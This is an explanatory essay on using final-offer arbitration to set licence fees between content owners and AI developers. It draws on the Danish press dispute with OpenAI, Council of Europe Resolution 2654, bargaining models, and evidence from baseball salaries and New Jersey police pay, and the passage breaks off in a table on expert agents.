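# Final-offer arbitration as a way to set AI content licensing terms

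## What final-offer arbitration is and why it is proposed for AI licensing

Final-offer arbitration settles a bargaining dispute by having each side give the arbitrator one proposal. The arbitrator must pick one of the two without changing it, and the choice binds both sides. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may set any terms, including a compromise. Employers and unions have used final-offer arbitration on and off since the nineteenth century. European politicians now want to use it for disputes between content owners and AI developers. Content owners are publishers, authors, record labels and others with rights in material that AI systems use, and AI developers are companies that build AI models or offer services based on them.

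One such dispute is in Denmark, where the Danish Press Publications' Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) bargains on behalf of 99 per cent of the country's news industry. In April 2024 it threatened to sue OpenAI unless the company agreed to a group licence. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, wrote in the Taipei Times in February 2025 that OpenAI's lawyer had called further communication unproductive. The culture minister appointed a mediator that month, but OpenAI refused to take part and the mediator stepped down. Rønde announced a lawsuit on 27 February 2026 in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*.

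Suppose that Danish law had sent the two sides to an arbitrator instead. Rønde gives no sums, so the figures here are invented. The publishers ask for 100 million kroner a year and OpenAI offers 20 million. After hearing the evidence, the arbitrator concludes that 50 million would be right. This is the arbitrator's preferred award, meaning the terms they would impose if free to choose. In conventional arbitration, the publishers get 50 million. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose either 20 or 100 million. Because 20 is closer to 50, OpenAI wins and pays 20 million. If the publishers had asked for 70 million, their offer would have been closer and they would have received the full 70 million.

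| Award, in millions of kroner (invented figures) | Publishers ask 100, OpenAI offers 20 | Publishers ask 70, OpenAI offers 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional: arbitrator imposes the preferred award of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Conventional: arbitrator splits the difference | 60 | 45 |
| Final-offer: arbitrator picks the offer nearer to 50 | 20 | 70 |

### The chilling effect and Stevens's remedy

The middle row of the table illustrates the standard complaint against conventional arbitration. If the arbitrator splits the difference, publishers who come down from 100 to 70 million kroner before the hearing lose 15 million, and OpenAI pays more each time it raises its offer. Parties who expect a split therefore hold back concessions, which writers on labour relations call the chilling effect. They also worried about a "narcotic" effect, in which parties who have used arbitration once keep returning to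 it instead of settling themselves. Dworkin (1977), in *Final Position Arbitration and Intertemporal Compromise*, describes how these two complaints led some scholars to conclude that arbitration and bargaining were incompatible.

In *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?* (1966), the American economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration as "a technique for imposing a cost of disagreement", modelled on the strike. A strike hurts both sides, and the prospect of that harm pushes them towards a deal. Arbitration that reliably lands in the middle removes this pressure. Final-offer arbitration restores it by making the arbitrator choose between the two sides' final offers, so one side will lose outright.

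The argument is that final-offer arbitration encourages settlement because each party can only estimate the arbitrator's preferred award. A more extreme offer brings a larger gain if the arbitrator picks it, but is less likely to be picked. A risk-averse party will therefore give up some of the possible gain for a better chance of winning, and move its offer towards its estimate. The other party does the same, so the offers draw together, and at some point both prefer a signed agreement to the expense and risk of a hearing. *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration* (Bloom and Cavanagh, 1987) likewise divides the cost of disagreement into the cost of the procedure itself and the cost to a risk-averse party of uncertainty about the award.

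On this view, a final-offer scheme works best when the parties settle without using it. Val Scott, a Toronto engineer whom some credit with inventing the method in 1964, saw no reason to make arbitration "just or pleasant". Other supporters compared it to a hydrogen bomb hanging over the bargaining table. *Final offer arbitration and the State Sector Act* (Geare, 1988), a sceptical review by a New Zealand management scholar, reports both remarks and concludes from them that final-offer arbitration is plainly a worse way to decide a dispute than conventional arbitration. A conventional arbitrator can adopt one side's offer or compromise when neither will do, while a final-offer arbitrator must pick one of the two. The method is therefore justified only if it makes the parties settle, or at least submit offers so close together that the choice hardly matters.

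Geare also doubts that arbitrators really split the difference, because either side could then dictate the result. If an employer with 320 staff demanded a cut to 250, a union that wanted no change could demand 390, making the midpoint 320. Parties do not bargain this way. Geare prefers the economist Henry Farber's explanation that awards fall near the middle because the parties place their offers on either side of the award they expect. Bloom and Cavanagh take a middle position, finding it more plausible that arbitrators weigh both the facts and the offers. In that case, a concession still moves the award against the party that makes it. This has a chilling effect on bargaining only if a party cannot take back a concession at the hearing and the arbitrator draws conclusions from it, conditions that Bloom and Cavanagh think usually hold. The effect would then be real, but weaker than if arbitrators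 simply split the difference.

Stevens predicted that final-offer arbitration would bring closer offers and more settlements. Some early evidence comes from New Jersey, which used both final-offer and conventional arbitration for public employees' pay in the early 1980s. According to Bloom and Cavanagh's figures, union and employer positions from 1981 to 1984 were on average about 3 percentage points of salary apart in conventional cases and 1.7 points apart in final-offer cases. The comparison is a little loose because conventional arbitration required both parties' agreement, and those who agreed may have differed from those who did not. Researchers disagreed about settlements. Bloom and Cavanagh reported in April 1987 that parties resorted to arbitration about as often under either system, but three months earlier *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987)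 had started from the observation that settlement rates were much higher under final-offer rules.

### What content owners sell, and why only some developers pay

A wage dispute concerns only the familiar matter of a year's pay, but content owners have two rather different things to sell to AI developers.

The first is permission for training, which means using content to build or adjust a model. Training involves copying at several stages, from scraping web pages through assembling and downloading datasets to the training run itself (Jensen, 2026, *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*). After the run, the developer can keep selling the model without returning to the source. Much of the bargaining therefore concerns existing copies, which a publisher does not get back by refusing a licence.

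The second is access for grounding, in which an AI service fetches content when a user asks a question and draws on it for the answer. Grounding needs a continuous supply of fresh material, which gives the owner something to withhold. It also harms owners more directly. European publishers complain that the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results pages answer readers' questions, so fewer people click through to the articles. The Danish lawsuit covers both the copying that went into OpenAI's models and the Danish press content that appears in ChatGPT's answers.

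Some AI developers pay for content and others do not. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), a running tally in the trade paper Press Gazette, shows that by November 2026 publishers were both signing deals and filing new suits, including one by Canadian publishers against Anthropic. Unsettled law explains a good part of the split, since a developer that expects to win in court has little reason to buy permission. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the US Justice Department had told a New York court that AI training is fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission or payment. In early November, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in their case against OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against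 New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Developers have tended to pay where the legal risk was concrete. Jensen recounts that, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, a judge held in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but would not extend this to the company's library of pirated copies, and the case ended in a financial settlement.

Rønde describes the same pattern in Denmark. By early 2025 her organisation had interim licences with all the search engines on the Danish market, including Google and Bing. Search engines' use of press articles falls under a right that EU law gave publishers in 2019. Companies that could dispute whether the law applied to them held out. Meta and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that the relevant articles of the law did not cover their social networks, and declined both mediation and arbitration. Apple refused a licence for its news app and eventually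 made the app unavailable in Denmark.

Bargaining power between AI developers and content owners is uneven for several reasons, and they do not all have the same remedy. A developer that passes over one newspaper's archive loses very little, while the newspaper loses the whole fee. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so an owner may be unable to prove that a developer used its work. Delay also favours the developer. In *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (2026), the resolution that grew out of Jensen's report, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe observes that news loses its commercial value quickly, and that platforms earn advertising revenue throughout a long lawsuit while publishers lose income they will not recover.

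Google is a special case because publishers may not be able to threaten to refuse a deal, as ordinary sellers can. The European Publishers Council told the European Commission in February 2026 that publishers must let Google use their articles in its AI features or lose visibility in its search engine, on which they depend for readers. The Commission had opened a formal antitrust investigation into those practices two months earlier, but these remain allegations.

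The committee behind Jensen's report heard that training requires billions of items and that clearing the rights in every one is virtually impossible. This is a fair point in developers' favour, and thousands of separate arbitrations would not solve the problem. Organisations such as DPCMO, which bargain for a whole industry at once, come closer to solving it. The committee also wanted collective licensing because it would include local and regional publishers too small to negotiate alone.

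### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Parliamentary Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments and passes resolutions that advise governments but do not bind them. Mogens Jensen, a Danish member, wrote the report of 1 April 2026 for the Assembly's culture committee. He recommended ten measures on AI and copyright, including compulsory final-offer arbitration modelled on a Danish proposal, which borrows from Australia's 2021 news code.

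Jensen names two outside experts who addressed the committee, neither of them from an AI developer. They were Eleonora Rosati, a professor of intellectual property law at Stockholm University, and Rønde, who had publicly urged the same mechanism a year earlier and whose organisation would be among the first to use it.

The Assembly debated the report on 23 April 2026. No member tabled an amendment, and the draft passed in a vote that required only a simple majority (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 2026). It became Resolution 2654. The paragraph on arbitration differs from Jensen's draft only by a comma. In it, the Assembly calls on member states to introduce "a compulsory final offer arbitration model" under which a negotiating party can ask the relevant national ministry for binding arbitration when another party has broken off negotiations or refused a request for them,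 or when talks "do not seem likely to lead to a result".

Speakers in the debate gave little explanation of why the arbitrator should have to choose between offers. Jensen and Valentina Grippo, an Italian member, spoke only of "binding arbitration", which Grippo backed for cases where technology companies refuse to follow the rules. Ričards Šlesers of Latvia asked for a fast track to binding negotiations so that platforms could not hide behind years of litigation. The resolution does not define the method or list the companies or uses it would cover. Under the method described in Jensen's explanatory memorandum, the arbitrator must accept one side's proposal in its entirety, and the winner can enforce the decision.

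Jensen gives two reasons for the method. He presents it as "a kind of fast-track litigation process", and he credits the Australian version with bringing Meta and Google to the negotiating table. Speed is a good reason to have some kind of arbitration, but a conventional arbitrator with a deadline could be just as quick. Only the second reason, pressure to settle, which is also the reason Stevens gives, favours the final-offer form.

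The Danish dispute shows that compulsion and the final-offer rule solve different problems. OpenAI declined to negotiate, and the publishers could not make it. It was not holding back concessions in the hope that someone would split the difference. Either conventional or final-offer arbitration would have forced it to take part. The final-offer rule starts to matter only after that, when a reluctant developer has to propose a figure.

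It is unclear whether final-offer arbitration suits AI licensing disputes. Stevens's reasoning assumes that the parties can roughly estimate the award the arbitrator would prefer, that they fear losing, and that they cannot simply leave. In pay disputes, both sides can look at comparable salaries, and the employer will still be there next year. AI licensing has few published prices, and a company can remove a service rather than pay for the content in it, as Apple did in Denmark.

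The second question is which deals the mechanism would produce. If the threat of arbitration leads parties to settle, most of its effects will be on deals negotiated without an arbitrator. Those effects include how much AI companies pay for training compared with grounding, and whether a regional weekly newspaper gets a deal at all.

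## How the parties choose their offers and when they settle

Stevens expected uncertainty about the award to draw the two sides' offers together and then lead them to settle. Around 1980, economists began to check this reasoning by modeling final-offer arbitration as a game in which each side chooses its best offer given what the other will do. The standard model comes from Henry Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980) and Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill's *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983).

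In a licensing dispute, a publisher asks for an annual fee and an AI developer offers a smaller one. The arbitrator picks the offer nearer to its own preferred award. Neither side knows that award, but both assign the same probabilities to its possible values. Any increase in the fee costs the developer exactly what the publisher gains. We assume for now that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that each cares only about its average result and values a sure $20m the same as an even chance of $15m or $25m.

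### From the preferred award to the two offers

The arbitrator's choice depends on whether their preferred award is above or below the midpoint between the offers. If the developer offers $15m and the publisher asks for $25m, the midpoint is $20m, so the developer wins if the arbitrator prefers $19m and the publisher wins if the arbitrator prefers $21m.

Now suppose the publisher raises its ask by one dollar. If it wins, it gets a dollar more. But the midpoint also moves up by 50 cents, and if the preferred award happens to lie in that 50-cent strip, the developer now wins a case that the publisher would have won. The publisher then loses the whole gap between the two offers. The chance of this is half of f(midpoint), where f is the density of the distribution, which measures how much probability sits on each dollar around a given figure. At the publisher's best ask, the gain and the loss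 balance:

chance that the publisher wins = ½ × f(midpoint) × gap

The developer faces the same choice in reverse. Lowering its offer by a dollar saves a dollar if it wins, but moves the midpoint 50 cents the wrong way, so at its best offer:

chance that the developer wins = ½ × f(midpoint) × gap

The right-hand sides are identical, so the two chances must be equal, and each is one half. The preferred award is therefore as likely to fall below the midpoint as above it, which makes the midpoint equal to the median of the distribution, m. Putting one half into either equation gives the gap:

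gap between the offers = 1 / f(m)

If the preferred award is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then f(m) is 1/(σ√(2π)) and the gap between the offers is σ√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations. Each offer is about 1.25 standard deviations from the median. *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (Gibbons, 1988) and *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) both use this result as a starting point for more complicated cases.

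Suppose both sides think the fee the arbitrator will consider fair has a median of $20m and a standard deviation of $4m. The developer offers about $15m and the publisher asks for about $25m, and neither can do better by changing only its own offer. The publisher's average award is $20m if it asks for $25m. If it asks for $35m, its chance of winning drops to 11 per cent and its average award to $17.1m. If it asks for $21m, it wins 69 per cent of the time, but its average award is only $19.1m.

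With a standard deviation of $10m, the offers are about $7.5m and $32.5m. When the arbitrator's preferred award is hard to predict, making an offer more extreme reduces a party's chance of winning only slightly, because the probability is spread over a wide range and a 50-cent shift in the midpoint rarely changes the winner. When the preferred award is easy to predict, the same shift changes the winner more often, so a more extreme offer is riskier. Powers recounts that Vincent Crawford, who published the first formal model in 1979, assumed the limiting case, in which both sides know the preferred award for certain, and found that final-offer arbitration then gives the same result as conventional arbitration.

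Offers of $20m from both sides would not be stable. If the developer offers exactly that, the publisher can ask for more without risk, because the worst it can get is $20m. Asking for $25m would win 27 per cent of the time and bring in $21.3m on average. This is why Brams and Merrill's paper is subtitled *There is no Median Convergence*.

Final-offer awards in this example also vary more than the arbitrator's preferred award. The award is either $15m or $25m, so its standard deviation is $5m, compared with $4m for the preferred award. Final-offer rules exclude awards between the two offers, where the arbitrator's preferred award is most likely to fall, but they also exclude very high and very low awards. Kong, Silveira and Tang point out in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* that the net effect on the spread could go either way in practice. They built a statistical model of police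 and fire pay arbitration in New Jersey and used it to simulate conventional cases under final-offer rules. The standard deviation of the awarded pay rise was 0.70 percentage points under final-offer rules and 0.62 under conventional arbitration, so the extra risk was modest.

### The settlement zone

The parties may foresee these offers and still prefer never to submit them. A hearing costs money, and each side will accept a somewhat worse deal to avoid paying for it. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, by Max Bazerman and Farber, gives the arithmetic. The publisher accepts any fee above the award it expects minus its own costs, and the developer accepts any fee below the award it expects plus its own costs. The settlement zone lies between the two limits:

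width of the zone = the two sides' costs added together − (award the publisher expects − award the developer expects)

If arbitration costs each side $1m and both expect an award of $20m, both would accept any deal from $19m to $21m. Suppose instead that the publisher expects $24m and the developer expects $18m. The publisher refuses anything below $23m and the developer refuses anything above $19m, so no deal is possible. A deal would become possible only if their combined costs rose from $2m to more than $6m.

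The first calculation does not depend on the final-offer rule. Risk-neutral parties with the same expectations would face the same settlement zone in conventional arbitration, because the average award is $20m either way. Final-offer awards vary more, but that gives risk-neutral parties no extra reason to settle.

The parties often expect different awards, usually in a way that prevents a settlement. In a bargaining experiment that Bazerman and Farber cite, participants put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their own final offer at 68 per cent on average, although the true average has to be 50 per cent. With licence offers of $15m and $25m, a publisher and a developer who were both that confident would expect awards of $21.8m and $18.2m. The $3.6m difference is more than enough to eliminate a settlement zone created by $2m of costs. With offers of $7.5m and $32.5m, the same overconfidence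 would make their expectations differ by $9m.

Bazerman and Farber assume, when they compare the two kinds of arbitration, that optimism is equally large under both. This favours the final-offer rule, because the same disagreement about the arbitrator can produce a wider gap in expected awards under that rule. Suppose the publisher thinks the arbitrator's preferred award centres on $24m, the developer thinks $18m, both put the standard deviation at $4m, and each knows that the other disagrees. In conventional arbitration, they expect awards $6m apart. In final-offer arbitration, each side thinks the arbitrator is more likely to choose its offer, so it makes a bolder one. Balancing gains and losses as before, the developer offers about $10.7m and the publisher asks for about $31.3m, with each side putting its own chance of winning at 77 per cent. The publisher then expects $26.6m on average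 and the developer $15.4m, a gap of more than $11m. Powers reports that David Dickinson (2006) similarly found that optimism drives final offers apart.

### What risk aversion changes

Most people and most small organisations dislike gambling with large sums, and Stevens's argument depends on this. Farber and Katz (1977) expressed his argument as a formula in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*. To avoid uncertainty, a risk-averse party will accept less than the award it expects. If both sides expect the same award, the part of the settlement zone that comes from risk equals half the variance of the award times the sum of the two sides' degrees of risk aversion. This part is zero if neither side minds risk, and negative if one side enjoys risk more than the other dislikes it.

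Farber and Katz worked this out for an award whose spread the parties cannot influence, but in final-offer arbitration each side influences the spread by choosing its own offer. In the licence example, suppose the publisher is moderately cautious and would take a sure $18.8m over a coin toss between $15m and $25m, while the developer stays risk-neutral. The table leaves out the cost of the hearing, which would widen every zone by the same amount.

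| Licence with a median of $20m; figures in $m | Standard deviation of 4 | Standard deviation of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Offers if both sides are risk-neutral | 15.0 and 25.0 | 7.5 and 32.5 |
| Offers if the publisher is risk-averse | 14.8 and 23.0 | 5.9 and 22.5 |
| Risk-averse publisher's chance of winning | 61% | 72% |
| Average award to the risk-averse publisher | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Settlement zone in final-offer arbitration | 19.0 to 19.8 | 14.6 to 17.8 |
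| Settlement zone in conventional arbitration | 19.2 to 20.0 | 15.0 to 20.0 |

The cautious publisher is the weaker party, even though it wins more often by asking for less. With a standard deviation of $10m, it would settle for as little as $14.6m, and the developer, knowing that the average award is $17.8m, has no reason to pay more than that. More generally, Farber's 1980 paper concludes that negotiated settlements are skewed against the more risk-averse side.

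Kong and colleagues find this pattern in New Jersey, where the unions were the cautious side and won 63 per cent of final-offer cases. Unlike in the table, the unions' caution slightly raised the average award in their simulations, because the arbitrator in their model draws information from the offers and allows for one side habitually asking for less. Judged before the hearing, the unions were still worse off, because the gain was too small to make up for the risk they disliked.

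The last two rows matter most for Stevens's argument. At low uncertainty, the zones in the two kinds of arbitration are almost equally wide. At high uncertainty, the zone is wider in conventional arbitration, at $5m compared with about $3m in final-offer arbitration. A cautious party in final-offer arbitration can reduce its risk by moderating its offer, so it has less reason to make concessions to reach a settlement. It has no such protection in conventional arbitration. Bazerman and Farber got the same result over a wide range of assumptions, using a model of arbitrators fitted to professionals' decisions in hypothetical pay cases. When both sides were fairly risk-averse, the zone was about 1.8 percentage points of pay in conventional arbitration and 0.7 in final-offer arbitration.

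The table also shows that publishers who campaign for the final-offer rule could end up with less money under it. If the parties split the zone evenly, the cautious publisher facing high uncertainty gets about $16.2m under the final-offer rule and $17.5m under conventional arbitration. These figures depend on an invented degree of caution and assume that the developer is indifferent to risk.

Farber and Katz's reasoning about wages suggests that a newspaper may be more cautious than an AI developer in a licensing dispute. They expected unions to be more risk-averse than public employers because wages are the members' main income but only one of the employer's many expenses. A newspaper that needs a licence fee to keep its newsroom open is in a similar position to the union, while a large AI developer has many other costs. Farber and Katz add that a public employer might even like the gamble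 if it could take credit for a good award and blame the arbitrator for a bad one. A developer could likewise blame a foreign tribunal for an unfavourable award. In that case, more uncertainty could shrink the settlement zone.

### When one side knows more

In the standard model, the offers do not influence the arbitrator's opinion, but in Gibbons's model they do. The employer and the union know the true state of their workplace better than the arbitrator, who investigates independently and also draws conclusions from their offers. Because both sides have the same information, their offers are equally far above and below their shared view of the right award, and the arbitrator can infer that view from the midpoint. The arbitrator's preferred award is a weighted average of the midpoint and the findings of the investigation. Each side has an incentive to mislead the arbitrator by adjusting its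 offer, but a more extreme offer still has a lower chance of winning, and in equilibrium the arbitrator is not misled.

In this model, the offers would differ even if the publisher and the developer both knew exactly what the content was worth. The arbitrator could then infer that value from the midpoint of the two offers. But both offers would be equally far from it, so the arbitrator would break the tie using the results of the investigation, which the parties cannot predict.

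In Gibbons's model, the final-offer rule has an advantage that has little to do with settlement. The arbitrator may impose either offer, so exaggerating is risky, and the offers are more believable than the claims parties make in conventional arbitration, where exaggerating carries no risk. Kong and colleagues estimate that the information New Jersey's arbitrators got from the parties was more than twice as precise under the final-offer rule. Conventional awards still came closer to the right pay rise as defined by law, because the arbitrators were free to use what they knew.

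In a licensing dispute, the developer knows how often its service fetches a publisher's articles and what it earns from the answers, and the publisher mostly does not. Bazerman and Farber describe how such an imbalance causes disputes even when neither side is overconfident. Suppose the articles are worth either $30m or $10m a year to the developer, and the publisher, unable to tell which, demands $20m. The developer may pay if the articles are worth $30m to it, but will refuse if they are worth $10m. Since any developer would claim the lower figure, the only convincing way to show that it is true is to go through an expensive dispute.

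*Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information*, William Samuelson's 1991 paper, models disputes in which each side has private knowledge about the value. Its main finding is that outcomes reflect the merits of the case only roughly, although the procedure should cost less to run than one that tries to draw out everything the parties know. The model also implies that the side with the more extreme offer is more likely to win, presumably because a party with a strong case asks for more and the arbitrator knows it. Kong and colleagues note that the opposite is true in New Jersey's records. This makes the model a doubtful guide to pay disputes, where both sides know much the same facts, but it may fit AI licensing better.

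Deck and Farmer's *Bargaining and Arbitration with Asymmetric Uncertainty* (2007) shows that final-offer arbitration can systematically favour the better-informed side by shifting the settlement zone in its direction. In laboratory tests, the agreed shares fitted this prediction, and the position of the zone seemed to cause more disputes. Their *Bargaining Over an Uncertain Value* studies a bargain in which one player gets a fixed payment and the other keeps whatever is left of an uncertain total. Conventional and final-offer arbitration then produce settlement zones of the same size, but the final-offer zone lies further in favour of the player who keeps the remainder. Under a flat annual licence fee, that player is the developer. A developer is therefore likely to benefit from the final-offer rule both because it knows more and because it holds the uncertain part.

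### Stevens's argument and a first dispute over AI

Uncertainty gives risk-averse parties a reason to settle, as Stevens argued. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* uses the risk aversion of at least one side to explain why most baseball pay negotiations settle without the arbitrator. Contrary to what Stevens thought, however, uncertainty does not bring offers together. According to Farber, more uncertainty widens the settlement zone but leads to more extreme awards when talks fail. This is awkward for Geare's view that the method is justified only if the parties settle or their offers end up close together, because the conditions that give cautious parties the strongest reason to settle also leave the arbitrator with the most extreme offers if they don't.

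The final-offer rule also doesn't reliably add to the pressure to settle, since conventional arbitration is uncertain too. Kong and colleagues calculate that switching between the two rules changed what arbitration was worth to a New Jersey union by less than 0.1 percentage points of pay, and they find little support in their data for Stevens's prediction. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening report that laboratory experiments also tend to go against the prediction, but note that most of those experiments gave both sides the same information.

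If final-offer arbitration does produce more settlements in some places, there must be another reason. Bazerman and Farber suggest two. The first is a weaker chilling effect. Under conventional arbitration, the two sides' best offers to the arbitrator are much further apart, about five times as far in one of their central cases, so a negotiator loses more by making a concession that can't be taken back at the hearing. The second is psychological. A negotiator who knows the arbitrator will pick one offer or the other has to think about how the other side's offer will look, while one facing a conventional arbitrator can ignore this. Both explanations are plausible for AI licensing, and neither requires either side to be risk-averse.

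The rest of the model fits a first AI dispute poorly, including its assumption that both sides hold the same probabilities. Powers justifies the bell curve by supposing that the arbitrator samples relevant industry data, but the first arbitrator to price a news archive for an AI developer would have few published prices to sample. The arbitrator's valuation would then be a guess, and the parties would find it hard to predict. The licence with a standard deviation of $10m is therefore the more realistic of the two examples, and the publisher and the developer would probably disagree about the median too.

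Farber and Katz expected such disagreement whenever a procedure is new, and thought it would fade as awards accumulated. They warned that studying a scheme after one, two or even three years could therefore be extremely misleading. If a government introduced final-offer arbitration for AI licensing, the number of hearings in the first few years would not show whether the method worked. The parties learn from past awards what arbitrators are likely to decide, so disagreement would fade more slowly if awards were confidential.

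The unsettled law on training could also split arbitrators into two camps. Suppose one camp doubts that the developer owes much and prefers awards around $14m, while the other prefers awards around $26m. Each camp has a standard deviation of $4m, and the parties do not know which kind of arbitrator they will get. The median is still $20m, but few arbitrators would choose an award near it, so the density there is low and the gap of 1/f(m) between the offers is large. The developer offers about $4.6m and the publisher asks for $35.4m. If the camps centre on $10m and $30m, the formula puts the developer's best offer below zero. No fixed pair of offers is then stable, because at least one side can always do better by changing its offer. Brams and Merrill's conditions for a stable pair rule out cases like this one. A statute specifying whether the arbitrator should assume that a licence is necessary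 would remove this problem before anyone made an offer.

A licence fee can also raise what the developer pays other publishers if they learn of it. If a $20m award would oblige the developer to pay others $10m more, it would pay up to $31m for a settlement that stayed secret, counting the $1m cost of the hearing. If the settlement became public and raised the price for others in the same proportion, the developer would pay at most about $20.7m. Secrecy therefore widens the settlement zone a great deal. The wish to avoid setting a price may do more than fear of the arbitrator to make a developer settle, but only if the scheme allows confidential deals, from which other publishers would learn nothing.

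The model also assumes that both sides will carry out the award. A developer that would close a service in a small country rather than pay more than $12m a year has capped its loss, so it has little reason to fear an ask of $25m. Licences usually have several terms, and deciding which of two packages is "nearer" to the preferred one is harder than comparing two numbers.

The assumption about the arbitrator's behaviour may be the easiest of these to change. Gibbons assumes that arbitrators cannot commit to a method of deciding before they see the offers, which he thinks describes normal practice, and he leaves open what rule would be best for an arbitrator who could. *Response to “Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration”*, a 1985 reply to Brams and Merrill, reports that the procedure is very effective under a different model of the arbitrator and suggests that arbitrators may have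 ways of making it work. An AI scheme could publish the valuation method and the kinds of evidence that count before the parties name their figures, which would give both sides a better idea of the award the arbitrator would prefer. Cautious parties would fear a hearing less and so have less reason to settle, but the offers would move closer together, and an optimistic publisher and an optimistic developer would differ less in what they expected of the arbitrator. The change would probably help overall in a first dispute, where divergent expectations are likely to be the larger obstacle to settlement.

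## What happened where the method was used for wages and medical bills

Baseball clubs, New Jersey towns and American health insurers have had to settle payments under final-offer arbitration, with very different results. More than nine in ten of the baseball players who still had no contract on deadline day in January 2026 agreed a salary without a hearing. In 2025, American doctors and hospitals started more than 2.5 million arbitrations against insurers. The rule for choosing the award was almost the same in baseball and medical billing, so most of the difference must come from the conditions under which it was used.

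### Baseball salaries

Major League Baseball has used the method since 1974. A player cannot sign with another club during his first years in the league. Once he is eligible for arbitration, usually after three seasons, he and his club bargain over his pay for the coming year. According to the league's guide, *Salary Arbitration and Arbitration Eligibility*, players and clubs without a deal by a January deadline exchange salary figures and may keep negotiating until a hearing in February. A panel of three then picks one of the two figures.

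On deadline day in 2026, about 150 Major League Baseball players settled and 18 exchanged figures with their clubs (*3 takeaways from arbitration deadline*, 2026). The number exchanging figures was 33 in 2023, 23 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. Twelve of the 2026 cases went to a decision, and the players won eight (theScore, *2026 Major League Baseball Salary Arbitration Winners and Losers*, 2026).

The median gap between the player's figure and the club's was about 14 per cent of the midpoint, as when a player asks for $5.75m and the club offers $5m. In the standard model, a gap that small means that the parties can predict the panel's preferred salary with a standard deviation of only about 5.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the less uncertain of the two licensing examples above. Baseball players and clubs have an unusual advantage in making this prediction, because the players' statistics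 and the contracts of similar players are public.

Cases with wider gaps were also less likely to settle. All seven cases with a gap wider than 16 per cent of the midpoint went to a hearing, while six of the other eleven settled. The gap seems to have been wide where player and club disagreed about what the panel would do, though 18 cases are too few to prove it. If wide gaps had mainly frightened cautious parties into a deal, wide-gap cases would have settled more often.

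The largest gap between offers in the system's history was in the case of Tarik Skubal, a pitcher who had twice won the award for the best in his league. He asked the Detroit Tigers for $32m and they offered $19m. The $13m gap was 51 per cent of the midpoint, about the same proportion as in the licensing example with offers of $15m and $25m. Click2Houston (2026) quotes a clause in the players' collective agreement under which panels must give particular attention to the contracts of players with similar service, unless the player has five or more years. Skubal was exempt, so he could compare himself with free agents, who can sign for any club. The panel gave him the $32m. The previous record award was $19.9m. Skubal's record as a pitcher was exceptional too, so the clause cannot explain the whole gap, but it shows how much the predictability of awards depends on a rule about which comparisons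 count.

Some clubs refuse to negotiate one-year contracts once the parties have exchanged figures. CBS Sports calls these "file and trial" teams and counts the Tigers among them. Their policy pushes players to settle before the exchange, which probably helps explain the rush of deals on deadline day.

From 1974 to the end of the 2026 hearings, owners won 362 cases and players won 278 (Fox Sports' *Marlins win arbitration hearing vs. pitcher Calvin Faucher*). Yet the owners tried to abolish salary arbitration in the 2021–22 labour talks, and the union resisted (Front Office Sports, 2026). The owners presumably cared more about the salaries clubs agreed to under the threat of a hearing than about the few that panels decided. It is unclear from baseball alone how much of its high settlement rate comes from the final-offer rule, because the league has no conventional arbitration to compare it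 with. Public information, a fixed calendar and a collective agreement that lists the criteria might produce many settlements under either rule.

### Police pay in New Jersey

Unlike baseball, New Jersey allows a comparison between final-offer and conventional arbitration. Police officers and firefighters there may not strike, and a 1977 law sent their unresolved pay disputes to arbitration. Until 1996, arbitrators used the final-offer rule unless both sides agreed to conventional arbitration. A state commission gave the two sides a list of seven arbitrators. Each side struck three names and ranked the other four, so an arbitrator who favoured one side would have got little work.

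Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, asked whether arbitrators applied the same standards in final-offer and conventional arbitration. They had 324 final-offer cases and 99 conventional ones from 1978 to 1980, decided by the same panel of arbitrators. They estimated the preferred awards that would best explain the arbitrators' choices in the final-offer cases, and compared them with the awards in the conventional cases, where arbitrators were free to set the amount. The two averages were 8.27 and 8.26 per cent in 1980, and 8.51 and 8.49 in 1979. In 1978 they were 7.41 and 6.55, a larger gap but still one that chance could produce. The choices that year also fitted poorly with the rule that arbitrators pick the offer nearer their preferred award, which Ashenfelter and Bloom attributed to confusion over a new law.

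Unions won between 65 and 73 per cent of the final-offer cases in those years because they asked for little, not because arbitrators were biased. In 1980 unions asked for 8.5 per cent on average, almost what arbitrators awarded in conventional cases, while employers offered 5.7. Bloom found in *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers* that arbitrated settlements were not significantly higher or lower than negotiated ones. Critics of an AI scheme will also count wins, probably after the first dozen awards, but win counts are weak evidence of bias unless the offers are known.

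The share of negotiations that ended in arbitration fell from 49 per cent in 1978 to 34 per cent in 1979 and 30 per cent in 1980. Ashenfelter and Bloom thought the fall was consistent with the idea that parties use arbitration less as they learn what arbitrators prefer. They still expected at least a quarter of negotiations to keep ending in arbitration, a far higher share than in baseball.

In *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl collected the written records of 896 final-offer cases from 1978 to 1995 and noted which parties had hired an expert, usually a lawyer.

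| Who hired an expert | Share of cases the employer won |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% |
| Union only | 19% |
| Employer only | 71% |
| Both sides | 45% |

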